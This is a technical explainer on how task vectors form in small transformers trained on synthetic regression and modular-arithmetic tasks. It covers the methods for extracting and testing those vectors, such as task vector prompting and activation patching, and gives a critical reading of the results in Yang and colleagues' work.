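# Task vectors in small transformers trained on synthetic in-context learning tasks: where they form, and how training can place them

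## In-context learning, task vectors and the synthetic tasks used to study them

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, the numbers set during training. A task vector is a single list of numbers, taken from the model's intermediate calculations, that encodes the task those examples demonstrate. Researchers reported such vectors in large language models in 2023. To find out when and where these vectors form, several groups have since trained much smaller models from scratch on artificial tasks such as linear regression, where the researchers know exactly what the task is.

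Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, give a prompt that shows the ability at work:

> Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →

A capable language model continues the prompt with "Yellow". No word in the prompt names the task, so the model has to infer it from the two demonstrations (the input-output pairs) and apply it to the query, "Corn".

In-context learning drew wide attention with the paper on OpenAI's model GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). It compared prompts with many demonstrations (typically 10 to 100), with one, and with none, which is called "zero-shot". On CoQA, a question-answering benchmark, GPT-3 scored 85.0 with many demonstrations, 84.0 with one and 81.5 with none. The zero-shot prompts still included an instruction in plain language, which helps explain how the model did so well without examples. The small-model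 experiments don't use natural language, so a zero-shot prompt contains only the query. If the model answers it better than chance, the information about the task must have come from somewhere other than the prompt.

### Tokens, layers, attention and hidden states

Almost all of this work concerns the transformer, the network design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. A stack of layers then revises these vectors one layer at a time. The vector at token position $i$ after layer $l$ is a hidden state, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write as $x_i^l$ in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

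Each layer makes two additions to the vector it receives. One comes from a feed-forward block, which works on a single position in isolation. The other comes from attention, the only part of the layer that moves information between positions. Attention consists of several "heads" that run side by side, and each head adds to position $i$ a weighted sum over that position and the ones before it:

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j^{l-1} W$$

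Training fixes the matrix $W$, but the head computes the weights $a_{ij}$ separately for each prompt by comparing the vector at position $i$ with the vector at each position $j$. The weights sum to one. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, illustrate how attention changes a word's vector with the example of "bank", which can come to represent a riverbank once attention has brought in information from "water", "mud" and "fish" earlier in the text. Because $j$ never exceeds $i$, a position cannot draw on later ones. After the last layer, a learned map converts the hidden state at the last position into a prediction.

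Since every layer adds to the running vector instead of replacing it, later layers can use what earlier layers added. Much interpretability research assumes that a property of the input, such as "furriness" in Beckmann and Queloz's example, corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. On this assumption, the further a hidden state lies along that direction, the more strongly the model represents the property. A task could also have a direction, which is why some researchers look for the task in a whole hidden state and others in a direction they compute from many hidden states.

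### The discovery in language models

Hendel and colleagues started from a question about how in-context learning divides up. Write $S$ for the demonstrations, $x$ for the query and $T$ for the transformer. They proposed that

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ condenses the demonstrations into one vector and $f$ applies that vector to the query without consulting the demonstrations again. Nothing in the architecture forces this split. The final position can attend to every demonstration in every layer, so the model could just as well mix the two jobs all the way up.

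To test whether the split holds, they copied the middle-layer hidden state at the last arrow from a prompt with demonstrations into a prompt with only a query and an arrow. They did this for 18 simple tasks (such as next letter of the alphabet, French to English, and country to capital) on openly available models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The models kept around 80–90% of their ordinary in-context accuracy with the copied vector, compared with 10–20% without it.

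A second experiment is, to my mind at least as telling.

Hendel and colleagues gave a LLaMA-family model prompts that demonstrated one task while injecting the vector of another. When the demonstrations called for the next letter and the vector came from a task of converting letters to upper case, the model produced the upper-case letter 77% of the time. With the other two pairs of tasks, it followed the injected vector in 78% and 95% of cases. So the vector can override the demonstrations in the prompt. However, the tasks were easy and had single-token answers, and the researchers did not explain how the model builds or uses the vector.

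In the same month, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, reached a similar result by studying attention heads. They looked for heads whose average output over good prompts could restore the right answer when inserted into a prompt with scrambled labels. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers of 16 heads, they summed the average outputs of the ten most influential heads to get what they call a function vector. Adding it to zero-shot prompts raised GPT-J's accuracy over six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, and the same method raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 8.2% to 83.8%. These scores count only queries that the model gets right with ten demonstrations, so in GPT-J the vector provides somewhat more than half of the accuracy gain that the demonstrations do.

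Todd and colleagues also tried a plain average of hidden states at one layer, which is closer to Hendel's vector, but it reached only 9.5% on GPT-J's zero-shot prompts. Differences in procedure probably explain much of the gap from Hendel's 80–90%. Todd and colleagues added their average at a fixed layer, whereas Hendel and colleagues overwrote the hidden state at whichever layer did best on held-out examples. Results about task vectors depend on such choices more than one would expect from the headline figures.

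The term "task vector" also has an older, different meaning. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) used it for the change in a model's weights after further training on one task, $\tau = \theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}}$. When they trained GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from its original weights, the share of toxic text it generated fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Such a vector has as many entries as the model has weights, and applying it changes the model for every later input. Hendel's vector is a single hidden state that the model computes while processing a prompt, and the weights don't change. The experiments on small transformers concern hidden states.

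### Why researchers train small models from scratch

*Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that the 2023 findings left open why these vectors exist and why they work better for some tasks than for others. These questions are hard to answer by studying a finished language model, because nobody can write down the exact rule behind "Apple → Red" or count how often the training text contained something like it, and for most models the intermediate stages of training are not public.

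Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, had by then worked out an alternative. They trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters on no text whatsoever. Each training prompt was a list of inputs and outputs from a linear function, $y = w \cdot x$, with a fresh random $w$ in 20 dimensions. The vector $w$ is the task latent, the hidden quantity that fixes the task, and the model never sees it directly. After training, the model's error on new functions was 0.02 with 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 with 40. (Least squares, the optimal method for this problem, reaches zero at 20.)

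Memorization cannot explain this, because even the best match among the 32 million weight vectors seen in training would leave an error of about 0.2. Garg and colleagues also measured how the prediction changes as the query changes. With 20 or more demonstrations, the direction of that change lined up almost perfectly with the true $w$. The model therefore behaves as if it had $w$, but these measurements do not show whether any single hidden state contains it.

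This set-up makes claims about task vectors testable. An experimenter who knows $w$ can compare a hidden state with it, retrain the model on a different number or kind of tasks, and save the model at any stage of training to see what has formed so far. The drawback is that the tasks are unlike natural language. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) takes the appearance of task vectors in small transformers as a sign that attention-based architectures form them in general, which is a broad conclusion to draw from a few regression problems.

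### Three synthetic tasks

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, built their experiments on three tasks.

In linear regression, the output is $y = w \cdot x$, where the input $x$ and the weight vector $w$ have six entries each. The inputs come from a standard normal distribution. The weight vectors come from six overlapping clusters, each centred on a vector with a single 1 and five 0s, and every entry varies around its centre with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each weight vector defines a task, so there are infinitely many tasks. The outputs contain no noise, so six demonstrations are almost always enough to determine $w$ exactly.

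Sinusoidal regression keeps the same inputs and weights but passes the result through a sine, $y = \sin(w \cdot x)$. This makes the task harder to infer, because different values of $w \cdot x$ can give the same output. An output of 0.48 could mean that $w \cdot x$ is 0.5, 2.64, or any of infinitely many other values. Each demonstration therefore narrows down $w$ without determining $w \cdot x$.

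The third task, discrete token offset, uses whole numbers from 0 to $C-1$, with $C = 1000$ by default:

$$f(x) = (ax + b) \bmod C$$

Here $a$ is 1, 2 or 3 and $b$ is 0, 1 or 2, which gives nine possible tasks. "Mod $C$" means the remainder after division by $C$. With $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, the input 5 gives 17. The input 417 gives $3 \times 417 + 2 = 1253$, and the remainder after division by 1000 is 253. For the query 900, the sum is 2702, so the right answer is 702.

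Someone who knew the nine rules could identify the task from the first pair alone, since only $a = 3$, $b = 2$ turns 5 into 17. One demonstration is enough for all but eight of the thousand possible inputs. The input 1 is one of the eight, because an output of 3 fits three different rules. The task latent is only one choice out of nine, whereas in linear regression it is six continuous numbers. The difficulty is that the transformer receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so training has to teach it the arithmetic as well as how to work out which rule applies.

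### The ordinary training loss

Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ of a model $M_\theta$ to make some measure of error, the loss, as small as possible. Yang and colleagues generate each prompt by drawing a task $f$ and then a series of inputs. Let $P_i$ be the part of the prompt with the first $i$ demonstrations and the next input:

$$P_i = [x_1, f(x_1), \ldots, x_i, f(x_i), x_{i+1}]$$

The ordinary training loss adds up the errors over these growing prefixes and averages over random prompts:

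$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \ell\big(M_\theta(P_i),\, f(x_{i+1})\big)$$

The function $\ell$ measures the error of one prediction; for regression, Garg and colleagues use the squared difference. In the example above, the first term compares the model's answer for 417, given only the pair (5, 17), with the correct 253. The second compares its answer for 900, given both pairs, with the correct 702. One pass through the model yields all the predictions, because no position can use information from later ones.

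In their basic experiments, Yang and colleagues set $k$ to 63 and use a three-layer transformer with 64-dimensional hidden states. They train it on a single graphics card for 300,000 steps of 256 new prompts each, or 76.8 million prompts in total.

The loss is computed only from predictions and correct outputs, so a model that estimates $w$, stores it and multiplies it by the query gets the same loss as one that reaches the same prediction another way. In linear regression, the least-squares prediction can also be written as a weighted sum of the earlier outputs, with weights that depend on how the query relates to the earlier inputs. A model can compute this sum without forming $w$.

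Even in this small model, a prompt with 63 demonstrations and a query has 127 tokens, which gives 381 hidden states across three layers. Finding the task vector is harder in large models. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) describes where to extract task vectors as still somewhat controversial, and *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (2026) says a practical drawback is that users must choose the layer or attention heads again for each task. When ordinary training produces a transformer that solves its task, is the task information in one place among the hidden states, and if so, where? Can a different training loss determine that place in advance?

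## How to test whether a hidden state carries the task

In Yang and colleagues' three-layer model, a hidden state is a list of 64 numbers, and reading them does not reveal whether the state encodes a task. The most direct test is to copy the state into a prompt that has no demonstrations and see whether the model can perform the task. Yang and colleagues call this task vector prompting. It adapts Hendel and colleagues' experiment on language models.

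### Task vector prompting, step by step

Every prompt in the small-model experiments starts with a special token $z$. Its initial vector is the same in all prompts, so it contains nothing about the task. It gives the experimenter a place to paste. The test then runs as follows:

1. Pick a task $f$ and run the model on $k$ demonstrations with no query, $[z, x_1, f(x_1), \ldots, x_k, f(x_k)]$.
2. Save the hidden state at the last output, $f(x_k)$, after layer $l$. Call it $\tau$.
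3. Run the model on the zero-shot prompt $[z, x_{\text{test}}]$. After layer $l$, overwrite the hidden state at $z$ with $\tau$ and let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Compare the prediction at $x_{\text{test}}$ with the correct answer, $f(x_{\text{test}})$.

Yang and colleagues call the positions where they look for the vector "task tokens", which in this format are $z$ and all the outputs. The state moves from the end of one prompt to the start of another. This disturbs the model less than it would disturb most transformers, because this model receives no explicit information about position.

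The experimenter saves the vector before the query appears because otherwise the state might contain the answer. In the earlier token offset example, a state that contained the answer for the query 900 would pass the test even if it held nothing about the rule. In Yang's format, the query comes after $f(x_k)$, so it can't affect the state there.

Hendel and colleagues had a harder time, because they take the state from an arrow that comes after the query. They put in a dummy query, such as "Plum", when saving the state and used the real query only in the second run. (They also tried blocking attention to the query, which worked poorly.)

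### A small example

Suppose the inputs have two entries and the task is $w = (2, -1)$, so that $f(x) = 2x_1 - x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are now the two entries of one input. An experimenter runs a three-layer model on the prompt

$$[z,\ (1,0),\ 2,\ (1,1),\ 1]$$

and saves the hidden state at the final 1 after each layer. The query is $(3, 1)$, and the right answer is 5. She then does the same with a second prompt for the same task, with demonstrations $(0,1) \to -1$ and $(2,1) \to 3$ and the query $(1,-2)$, for which the right answer is 4. The predictions below are invented, but they show how the results fit together.

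| Prompt and paste | Prediction for (3, 1) | Prediction for (1, −2) | Summed squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, no paste | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| Zero-shot, paste after layer 1 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| Zero-shot, paste after layer 2 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 0.25 |
| Zero-shot, paste after layer 3 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| Demonstrations present, no paste | 4.9 | 4.1 | 0.02 |

Pasting the state after layer 2 works best. After layer 1, this imaginary model has not finished combining the demonstrations. Pasting after layer 3 has no effect, as in any three-layer model with this format, because the query's position can only pick up the pasted state through attention in a later layer, and there is no later layer.

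Yang and colleagues count a task vector as successfully formed when the error under task vector prompting is close to the in-context error and lower than the zero-shot error. The second condition is needed because, if the model had never learned the task, all three errors would be about equally high, and the vector would match in-context performance without carrying the task. The criterion sets no threshold for "close". In the example, the pasted vector removes more than 99% of the zero-shot error but still leaves an error twelve times the in-context one, so it could reasonably be called either strong or incomplete.

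### Choosing the layer, and the two meanings of N

The search in the example generalises to any number of prompts. For a task $f$, Yang and colleagues generate $N$ prompts with fresh inputs and give each its own query. Write $\tau_l^j$ for the state saved after layer $l$ in prompt $j$, and $M(P; \tau)$ for the model's prediction on prompt $P$ with $\tau$ pasted in. The chosen layer is

$$l^\star = \arg\min_l \sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell\Big(f(x_{\text{test}}^j),\ M\big([z, x_{\text{test}}^j];\ \tau_l^j\big)\Big)$$

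As written, the formula uses $N$ only to pick a layer. Each vector is used for the query in its own prompt, and no step averages the vectors. But Yang and colleagues write in an appendix that a larger $N$ yields "more concentrated and purified task vectors", which makes sense only if several prompts contribute to one vector. They also explain $N = 1$ as extracting the vector from a single prompt. The first author's dissertation, *Internal Representations, Computation, and Efficiency in Transformers* (Yang, 2026), agrees with the formula and describes inserting a vector at a layer "determined by the N demonstrations".

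Averaging hidden states across prompts would be normal practice. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes task vectors as typically averages over many prompts. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024), a study of language models, averaged hidden states over 100 prompts and then chose the best layer.

The results also fit averaging better. Yang and colleagues found that the error falls as $N$ grows, even in a model trained to hold the vector at a known layer. If the $N$ prompts were used only to choose the layer, and the researchers measured the error on those same prompts, the error should look lower when $N$ is small, because with one prompt the search can pick whichever layer happened to do well on it. If they tested on different prompts, the choice of layer could explain the fall, since one prompt may select a bad layer, but this explanation is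 strained when training has fixed the layer. Most likely the prompts are used both to choose the layer and for averaging, and the formula leaves out the averaging.

This affects how to read the reported errors, which use $N = 50$ by default. Suppose that after one demonstration the state held only the product $y\,x$. A single such product does not determine $w$. But when the inputs are standard normal, the average of $y\,x$ over many prompts is exactly $w$:

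$$\mathbb{E}[y\,x] = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top]\,w = w$$

An averaged vector could therefore contain the whole task even if no single prompt's state did. It also draws on 50 times as many demonstrations as the in-context prediction it is compared with, which favors the vector when each prompt has few demonstrations.

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) chose the layer for each task on 50 queries and tested the vectors on the rest of the dataset, which had 512 query-answer pairs for most tasks. With three layers and 50 prompts, choosing the layer and testing the vectors on the same prompts probably inflates the result only slightly, but the inflation grows with the number of layers and positions searched.

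### Four ways to extract the vector

A task vector can also be inserted without overwriting. Yang and colleagues compared four methods to test whether an encoding that one method detects is also detected by another. In the table, $h^l$ is the task token's state after layer $l$ in the prompt with demonstrations, $\tilde h^l$ is its state in the zero-shot prompt, and $q^l$ is the test query's state.

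| Method | New state at the task token |
|---|---|
| Replacement | $h^l$ |
| Added difference | $\tilde h^l + (h^l - \tilde h^l)$ |
| Added principal direction | $\tilde h^l + \text{PCA}(h^l - \tilde h^l)$, then rescaled |
| Learned mixing | $\alpha_l h^l + \beta_l q^l$, at every layer |

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Here it is meant to keep what the differences share and discard what is specific to one prompt. It needs several differences, so this method at least must combine prompts. Yang and colleagues also applied PCA to the states of all layers joined together, but the resulting predictions were close to random.

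In the learned method, the coefficients start at $\alpha_l = 0.1$ and $\beta_l = 1$, so the model begins with mostly its own zero-shot state. Training then adjusts the coefficients over 100 passes. This is the only one of the four methods that writes to every layer at once. It did slightly worse than the others, possibly because of the starting values, which Yang and colleagues did not try to improve.

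All four methods detected an encoding in the default prompt format, but the first two are the same operation in that format, so they don't confirm each other independently. Adding $h^l - \tilde h^l$ to $\tilde h^l$ gives back $h^l$, so the two methods match whenever the state subtracted and the state added to are identical. They are identical here because $z$ comes first, can attend only to itself, and so has the same zero-shot state for every query. The two methods can differ in formats where the task token follows the query, or if the experimenter rescales the result.

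### Clustered, decodable, transferable

Researchers also look for task encodings without pasting anything, and these tests support weaker conclusions.

One test is to plot hidden states from several tasks and see whether they cluster by task. Hendel and colleagues collected 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, with different demonstrations and dummy queries, and found a distinct cluster for each task. The states therefore depend more on the task than on the examples. However, states for a translation task and an alphabet task could separate merely because one prompt is full of French words and the other is full of single letters.

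Synthetic tasks make this easier to rule out. Yang and colleagues plotted states for three weight vectors that each have a single 1 and five 0s, so the output is a copy of one input entry. Outputs have the same distribution under all three tasks, so differences in output distribution can't explain the clusters. However, using three well-separated tasks does help clusters appear. Weight vectors vary continuously, and states from the full range of tasks could encode $w$ perfectly without forming clusters.

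A decoder, a separate program that predicts the task from the hidden state, gives a more exact measure. Han and colleagues collect 100 states per task and predict that each state belongs to the task that most of its ten nearest neighbours come from. Their "task decodability" score is the share of correct predictions. With four equally common tasks, guessing would score about 25%. For a continuous task latent, one can instead fit a linear map from the state to $w$ and measure the error on new prompts.

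High decodability shows that a state contains enough information to identify the task, but the decoder may be inferring the task from that information when the model does not. Suppose a state in the token offset task contains only the pair (5, 17). That pair is enough to identify the rule, so a sufficiently flexible decoder could name the task even if the model had inferred nothing. Using a simple linear decoder reduces this risk, but later layers may still not use the information it finds.

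Li and colleagues found a large gap between decoding a task from a hidden state and restoring the task with that state in Google's Gemma 3 language models. They trained linear decoders to tell 14 tasks apart from the hidden states at the tokens that format a prompt, such as "Q", "A" and the colons. The decoders were almost perfect at all of these tokens once the prompt contained a full example. But when they pasted the states into the matching positions of zero-shot prompts, only the state at the colon just before the answer reliably restored the task. With states from the other tokens, the models' accuracy was close to zero on most tasks. The decoders succeeded partly because different tasks used different vocabulary, but their accuracy stayed high on a subset of tasks with shared vocabulary.

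Task vector prompting tests for the stronger property, that the state is transferable. When it succeeds, the state contains enough information about the task for the model's later layers to use. It does not show whether the model relies on this state in an ordinary prompt, where the demonstrations remain available. One reason for caution is that a language model can evidently respond to a task vector in places where one would not normally form. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang et al. (2026, a different group) trained task vectors directly instead of copying them from the model, and the trained vectors worked at arbitrary layers and positions.

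### Patching between two tasks

An experimenter can test whether the model relies on a state by replacing that state while leaving the demonstrations in place. In this method, called activation patching, the experimenter copies an internal value from one run of a model into another and observes how the output changes. Task vector prompting is the special case in which the receiving prompt demonstrates no task.

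In the example with $w = (2, -1)$, we can test a hidden state by replacing it with the matching state from a prompt that demonstrates a different task, $w' = (0, 1)$. The first prompt keeps its demonstrations and its query $(3, 1)$, for which the original task gives 5 and the new one gives 1. If the model now predicts about 1, the state controls which task it performs. If it still predicts about 5, this state doesn't determine the prediction. A prediction far from both, such as 40, would suggest that the replacement broke the calculation.

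When a hidden state from one task is injected into a prompt for another, it is better to compare the output with both tasks' answers than to report only that the error rose, because almost any damage raises the error. Hendel and colleagues did this in their conflicting-task experiment, counting how often the model gave the injected task's answer.

Han and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on regression tasks with 16 inputs. The tasks fell into four groups, each depending on a different set of four inputs. At layer 5, they replaced the model's state with the average state for one of the groups. After training had converged, the average for the correct group lowered the error, and the average for any other group raised it considerably. Since the correct group's average helped, the harm from the others can't come just from replacing a detailed state with an average. This shows that the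 state conveys which four inputs matter, but not that it contains their exact weights, which differ from prompt to prompt within a group.

### How the tests can miss a real encoding

A failed transfer is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the model may hold the task in a form that the experiment can't move. For example, the encoding may be split over several positions. If the state at one output records the first three entries of $w$ and the state at another records the rest, the zero-shot prompt has room for only one of them, which isn't enough. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) reports a possible example in a language model. On a knowledge task, a single pasted vector built from three or more demonstrations worked as well as the demonstrations themselves. On a categorisation task with two possible answers, accuracy with a single pasted vector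 stayed near 50%, which is chance. The researchers concluded that the categorisation task has no single task vector and turned to patching vectors at several positions.

Redundancy causes a different mistake. If several positions each hold a complete copy of $w$, any one of them should pass task vector prompting, but patching between tasks may find no effect because the query can still read the original task from the other copies. An experimenter who ran only the patching test would wrongly conclude that the state is unrelated to the task. Replacing all the copies at once would reveal the effect, but this requires knowing where they are.

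The pasted state may also differ from any state that normally occurs at that position. In $[z, x_{\text{test}}]$, the query's position can attend to two positions, including itself, whereas after 63 demonstrations it can attend to 128. An attention head that usually averages over many outputs now receives only one pasted state, at a position that otherwise always holds the constant state of $z$. The later layers may therefore predict poorly even if the pasted state contains $w$ exactly.

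Li and colleagues found direct evidence that the position where a state is pasted affects whether it restores the task. States taken from the colon after "Q" mostly failed when pasted at the same colon in a zero-shot prompt, but partly restored the task when pasted at the colon before the answer. The states therefore held usable information, and some of the failures at the first colon were due to the pasting position.

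Pasting at a single layer erases whatever the receiving position had built up in the layers below, which the later layers may also need. Li and colleagues give this as one possible explanation for their results on two counting tasks, where vectors from 32 demonstrations recovered less than half of the in-context accuracy, although the models did improve at these tasks with more demonstrations. Adding a vector instead of overwriting the state did not solve the problem. They suggest intervening at several layers at once, which would also capture a task encoding spread across layers.

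## What ordinary training produces in small transformers

A small transformer trained only to predict outputs can form a task vector, but usually a weak one. Yang and colleagues found the strongest effect in a three-layer model trained on linear regression with six inputs. When they pasted its hidden states into zero-shot prompts, the mean squared error fell to about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. On regression tasks the effect faded in deeper and wider models, and it was absent in both prompt formats they tried that put a separator token between each input and its output.

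The model is a small version of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. It has four attention heads in each layer and no positional embeddings, which are the vectors GPT-2 uses to mark each token's position in the prompt.

### What an error of 0.25 means

The weight vectors in this task come from six clusters, so a hidden state could hold the exact weights or only the cluster they belong to. A short calculation gives the error to expect in each case. Suppose the true function is $w \cdot x$ and a model predicts $\hat w \cdot x$. With standard normal inputs, its expected squared error is $\|\hat w - w\|^2$. A model with no information about the task does best by using the average of all weight vectors, which has 1/6 in every entry. Write $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of each entry around the centre of its cluster. The error of guessing is then

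$$\mathbb{E}\|w\|^2 - \|\mathbb{E}\,w\|^2 = (1 + 6\sigma^2) - \tfrac{1}{6}$$

A model that knew the cluster and nothing else would use the cluster's centre as its estimate, which leaves an error of $6\sigma^2$.

| What the model knows | Error if σ = 1/4 | Error if σ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the task | 1.21 | 2.33 |
| Only the cluster | 0.375 | 1.5 |
| The exact weights | 0 | 0 |

The paper gives the covariance of each cluster as $I/4$, which means $\sigma = 1/2$. That would put guessing at 2.33, almost twice the reported 1.2. A standard deviation of 1/4 fits the reported figure well, so the paper probably states a standard deviation where it should state a variance. Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, describe the clustered task distribution that Yang and colleagues adapted, and they do specify its spread by a standard deviation. (Another possibility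 is that $\sigma$ really is 1/2 and the reported errors are half the squared difference, which would put guessing at 1.17. Knowing only the cluster would then cost 0.75.)

On either reading, 0.25 is lower than the error from knowing only the cluster. In Lin and Lee's analysis, an ideal predictor uses the demonstrations both to identify the task's cluster and to move its estimate away from that cluster's centre. Identifying the cluster has the larger effect when there are few demonstrations. The pasted vector seems to also carry some information about where the task lies within its cluster. With $\sigma = 1/4$, an error of 0.25 means each of the six weights is typically off by about 0.2, compared with about 0.45 for guessing.

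However, this figure comes from 50 prompts per task, and averaging their hidden states, as the procedure probably does, could create much of the precision. If each state held only the product $y\,x$ from a single demonstration, the average of 50 such products would estimate $w$ with an expected squared error of

$$\frac{(6+1)\,\mathbb{E}\|w\|^2}{50} = \frac{7 \times 1.375}{50} \approx 0.19$$

again taking $\sigma = 1/4$. That is already better than 0.25. With one product from one prompt, even the best linear estimate of $w$ would leave an error above 1.

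Yang and colleagues repeated the test with 1, 2, 5, 10 and 50 prompts. With one prompt, the ordinarily trained model did no better than guessing. Transfer improved steadily with more prompts but was still slightly worse than in-context learning at 50. So the evidence for a task vector in this model depends on combining prompts. Hendel and colleagues needed only one prompt per vector in their language models.

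Yang and colleagues suggest that regression is harder in this respect because its weights are continuous, so two tasks can be very close to each other. This plausibly explains why small errors in the vector matter. But it can't be the whole explanation, because a guess is wrong by far more than the distance between neighbouring tasks, and a single prompt with 63 noiseless demonstrations contains all the information needed to compute $w$.

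### The encoding after layer 2

The experimenters could take the state from three places: the input to the first layer, the output of layer 1, or the output of layer 2. They mostly found the best transfer after layer 2. Yang's dissertation, which revises the paper, reports that the procedure selected this layer almost exclusively, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. Vectors from the other two places gave much higher errors.

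With only three layers, the model probably has little alternative to forming the task vector after layer 2. An output alone gives almost no information about $w$, so the state at $f(x_i)$ first has to take in the matching input $x_i$, which it can do in layer 1. Layer 2 can then combine many input-output pairs into one vector. The query needs one more layer to read that vector, and layer 3 is the last. If this is right, the location in this model is weak evidence of where the task vector would form in a deeper one.

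Yang and colleagues looked for signs of the encoding in the hidden states. They used PCA to plot the states at $z$ and at the second, fourth, sixth and eighth outputs for three tasks. After layer 2 the states began to group by task, though with considerable overlap. Each of the three tasks is the centre of a different training cluster, so the plot cannot show whether the states also distinguish tasks within a cluster.

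They also plotted the attention pattern of one head in layer 2. At each input $x_i$, the head attends mainly to the preceding output, $f(x_{i-1})$. At each output, it attends to that output and the previous output. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a running summary, in which the task information held at the previous output is updated at each output and is then passed to the next input.

There are two problems with this interpretation. First, a head in layer 2 reads states that layer 1 produced, but the PCA plot shows clusters only after layer 2. Unless the paper numbers attention layers from zero, this head cannot be reading the encoding that the transfer test found. A similar pattern in layer 3 would be better evidence. Second, if each output attends only to its neighbour, information travels just one demonstration per layer, so after two layers the state at an output could depend on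 the last three outputs at most. Estimating six unknown weights requires information from further back, so other heads must supply some of it.

### More layers and more inputs

To find out when the encoding forms, Yang and colleagues varied the number of inputs from four to nine and the number of layers from three to eight, with the hidden state width fixed at 64. Transfer was strongest with four to seven inputs and three to five layers. For these smaller problems, the encoding was strong and stable at particular depths, but it was noisy in most combinations of inputs and layers, and almost absent with nine inputs.

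They report that the encoding was most pronounced with six inputs and three layers, so many of their other experiments use that combination. The result of 0.25 is therefore close to the best that ordinary training achieved across these settings, and a model chosen at random from the same grid would probably do worse.

When each layer of the deeper models was examined separately for six inputs, the best layer varied more as depth increased from four layers to six. At five and six layers, no single layer consistently encoded the task, and the average transfer result looked random. Eight-layer models trained in the ordinary way were also close to chance.

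Because the averages combine results from short and long prompts, they don't show that the encoding in the five-layer model with six inputs was present for the first few demonstrations and then faded. The deeper model can therefore form a transferable encoding early in the prompt, but it doesn't keep it in that form.

Yang and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of depth. A deeper model may have enough capacity to approximate the least-squares prediction without relying on a stored task, or it may store the task across several layers. They present the first as a possibility and describe the second more confidently. A test that pastes one state at one layer would fail in both cases, so the correct explanation cannot be determined from the depth results.

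### Different tasks, different layers

A deeper model can still form a clear encoding. On sinusoidal regression, where $y = \sin(w \cdot x)$, Yang and colleagues trained a six-layer model of the same width and found that layer 3 usually gave the best transfer. In her dissertation, Yang changed the function to $\sin(0.5\,w \cdot x + b)$, with a random shift $b$ for each task, and layer 3 again gave the best transfer at nearly all prompt lengths. Vectors from the other layers gave errors close to those from guessing, or worse.

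The task vector formed at a different location in the token offset task, where the model infers a rule such as $3x + 2$ and takes the remainder. The paper's text reports that layer 5 was chosen most often and other layers occasionally, while a figure caption places the encoding "in the last layer". These probably describe the same result. Elsewhere the paper calls layer 7 of an eight-layer model the last layer, evidently meaning the last one at which a pasted vector can still affect the query. If the offset model has six layers, as the surrounding text suggests, layer 5 is the last in this sense.

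| Task | Layers | Width | Layer with the best transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 3 | 64 | 2 |
| Linear regression | 5 or 6 | 64 | No consistent layer |
| Sinusoidal regression | 6 | 64 | 3 |
| Token offset | Probably 6 | 256 | 5 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that task complexity influences the depth at which the vector emerges. The table supports only the weaker conclusion that location depends on the task in some way, because the models also differ in size. The offset model is four times as wide as the sinusoidal one, and the clear result for linear regression comes from a model half as deep. The only close comparison is between linear and sinusoidal regression at six layers and width 64, and those two differ in whether a clear layer exists at all.

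The paper also compares its results with language models inconsistently. It says in one place that Hendel and colleagues' vectors emerge around the middle layers and in another that they emerge in the early layers, and it uses the second description to contrast them with the three-layer model. More recent evidence favours the middle layers. Yan and colleagues selected the layers where hidden states best reflected the task, and in pretrained models these were 41% to 71% of the way through the network. In some of their experiments, the clear structure had disappeared by the last layers, where the model probably recodes the task to predict the next token. Layer 2 of 3 and layer 3 of 6 both fall within Yan and colleagues' range, but the agreement is weak evidence for the three-layer model because it has so few layers.

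### How many demonstrations

In several of the deeper models, the task vector improved only at first as the prompt got longer, even though more demonstrations provide more information about the task. Yang and colleagues found the clearest encoding just before the in-context error levelled off. The best point was around the fourth demonstration in models with five inputs and four layers, and in those with seven inputs and four, five or six layers. (Yang's dissertation reports a best point around the fifth, which may only reflect a different way of counting.) After that, transfer fell to the level of guessing, although the models still predicted well in context.

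With seven inputs, four or five demonstrations are too few to determine the weights, so the clearest task vector in these models is an estimate that the model forms while the task is still partly uncertain. The clustered distribution helps the model make this estimate, because a few demonstrations can often identify the cluster before they determine the individual weights.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the model first represents the task compactly and then spreads the information across more of the prompt, which would explain why a single state stops being enough. But the test also becomes less realistic as the prompt grows. A model may learn to read the task differently in short and long prompts, and the pasted state has to work in a prompt that resembles only the short ones.

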